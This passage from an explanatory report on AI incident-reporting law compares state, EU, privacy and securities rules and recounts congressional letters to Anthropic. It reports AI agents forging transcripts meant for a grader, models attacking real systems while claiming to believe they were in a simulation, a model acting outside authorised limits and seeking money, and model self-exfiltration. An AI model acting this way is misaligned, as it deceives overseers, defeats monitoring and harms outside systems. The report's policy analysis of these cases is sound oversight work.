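The law has three other categories. Two also require actual harm. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and the other covers death or injury from a loss of control over a model. The third covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that deception.

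OpenAI's July incident shows that this last category could be hard to apply. The agents tampered with transcripts they expected a grader to read, but injured nobody. ExploitGym tested hacking, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it had designed the test to produce deception. But it could argue that small, obvious forgeries did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version the legislature first passed in 2025, a theft of weights was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not happened. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, so a theft that injures no one is probably no longer reportable under either law. The act's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than California's.

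The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a category separate from death and injury, and includes the exfiltration of model weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. Companies that have signed the code must send a first report within five days of learning of such a breach, then regular updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

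| | When an incident involving weights counts | First report | Who receives it | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable police or safety agency | Anonymised yearly totals and summaries, from 2027 |
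| New York, RAISE Act | Probably only with harm, as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from that office |
| EU Code of Practice | If the breach is serious, with or without injury | Five days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Every reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have anything to report. An auditor could check whether the company's monitoring would detect incidents.

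SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for honest and reasonable mistakes. A large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. This should discourage outright lies, but it helps readers less when a developer's statement of "no evidence" is accurate but narrow.

### Rules on personal data and investors

Privacy laws apply to many more companies than the AI laws do, and they can require a report even when no one is physically injured. Under the EU's data protection law, a company has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

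California's breach law generally gives companies 30 days to notify affected residents. If more than 500 are affected, the company must also send a sample notice to the state's attorney general, who publishes these notices online, creating a useful public record of dates and types of data. However, the law covers only listed kinds of personal information, such as a name with a medical record, or an email address with a password. A stolen chat about a divorce may fall outside the list, even though its author might consider it more sensitive than a password.

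Securities rules can apply to thefts of model weights and research secrets. A company that reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as Google's owner Alphabet, must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay deciding whether an incident is material. The US attorney general can postpone a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

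So Alphabet might have to tell investors about a theft of model weights that SB 53 would not require it to report to the state. But it might conclude that losing one model was not material to a company of its size. The rule protects investors, and a theft could be dangerous without much effect on the share price.

### Casar's letters to Anthropic

Legislators can ask about incidents that no reporting law covers. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar and 21 other members of the House of Representatives sent Anthropic a letter about the break-ins it had announced in July (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked Anthropic to answer 17 numbered questions, many with several parts, and to release its logs publicly, all by 24 August.

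In their letter, the legislators asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action by its models, and on what basis. They also questioned its claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. The evidence for this claim seemed to be the models' own written reasoning, and the legislators cited Anthropic's research showing that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the claim in other ways, such as by rerunning the same episodes with changes.

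Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient". He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. According to Casar, the reply left out how often Anthropic's internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, how a model had tried to obtain money, what the models' instructions were, and which incidents staff had to report to company leaders or the government.

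Casar's letter is a critic's account of Anthropic's reply, with quotations he chose. But it links to the full reply, so anyone can check whether a question he lists went unanswered. His complaint that Anthropic failed to "fully" answer most questions is partly a judgement, though the missing logs are a matter of fact.

In one of the quotations, Anthropic admitted that Claude Mythos 5 had "correctly identified" that publishing a malicious package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic also stated that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented" the behaviour in the three incidents. Casar correctly objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. Testing it would require running the public safeguards on the original episodes.

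Anthropic's reply mentioned follow-up experiments but, according to Casar, gave very little information about the results. He asked for full answers by 15 September. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from the tests and who was responsible for reviewing them, which would help readers judge how likely Anthropic was to notice a break-in.

Six days before the new deadline, Anthropic published the report that disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew its confident explanation of what the models had believed. It also released one transcript. The report therefore answered two of the best questions in the first letter. That doesn't show that the letters caused the change, because the experiments were already under way in August and METR had also asked for files.

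A congressional committee can subpoena a company's records, and refusing a valid subpoena can be a crime. The 22 members of Congress who signed the August letter were all Democrats, then the minority party in the House, and could not issue a subpoena themselves, so Anthropic was free to leave their questions unanswered. Its reply was also unsworn. The federal law on false statements to Congress may not apply to it, because that law covers inquiries under the authority of a committee or similar body, and the letter came from individual members.

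The letters are still useful evidence because they put specific, dated questions on the record. If a company later discloses something it left out of an answer, readers can see that it had been asked about it.

### Confidential reports or public ones

The argument for confidential reporting is that regulators will learn more, and sooner. A company writing for the public has to worry that a rival, a plaintiff's lawyer or another intruder will read every detail, so it has reason to wait and say little. In a confidential report, the company can name the victim, describe an unfixed flaw and admit what it doesn't know. A regulator that receives reports from several labs may also notice that the same group has attacked all of them.

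However, a regulator may have too few skilled staff to test what a company tells it. Publication lets people with other evidence check the company's account. Hugging Face could correct OpenAI's claim about its production database because OpenAI had made the claim in public. A regulator with only OpenAI's report might have accepted the mistaken claim.

Public reports also warn other companies. Anthropic searched its own tests only after OpenAI's admission, and found break-ins that it had missed. If OpenAI had told only a government office, Anthropic might not have looked until much later. A regulator could send out a warning without naming the company, but would have to do so within days. California's anonymised yearly summary would be too slow, and officials may have to make it vague to keep it anonymous, because so few companies build the largest models.

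A company could combine the two kinds of report by sending the regulator a full confidential account within days and then, once any flaw is fixed, publishing the dates, the kinds of material involved and a description of its search. The regulator could hold back victims' names and technical details for as long as necessary. Publishing the rest would let outsiders challenge the company's account while the logs that could settle a dispute still existed.
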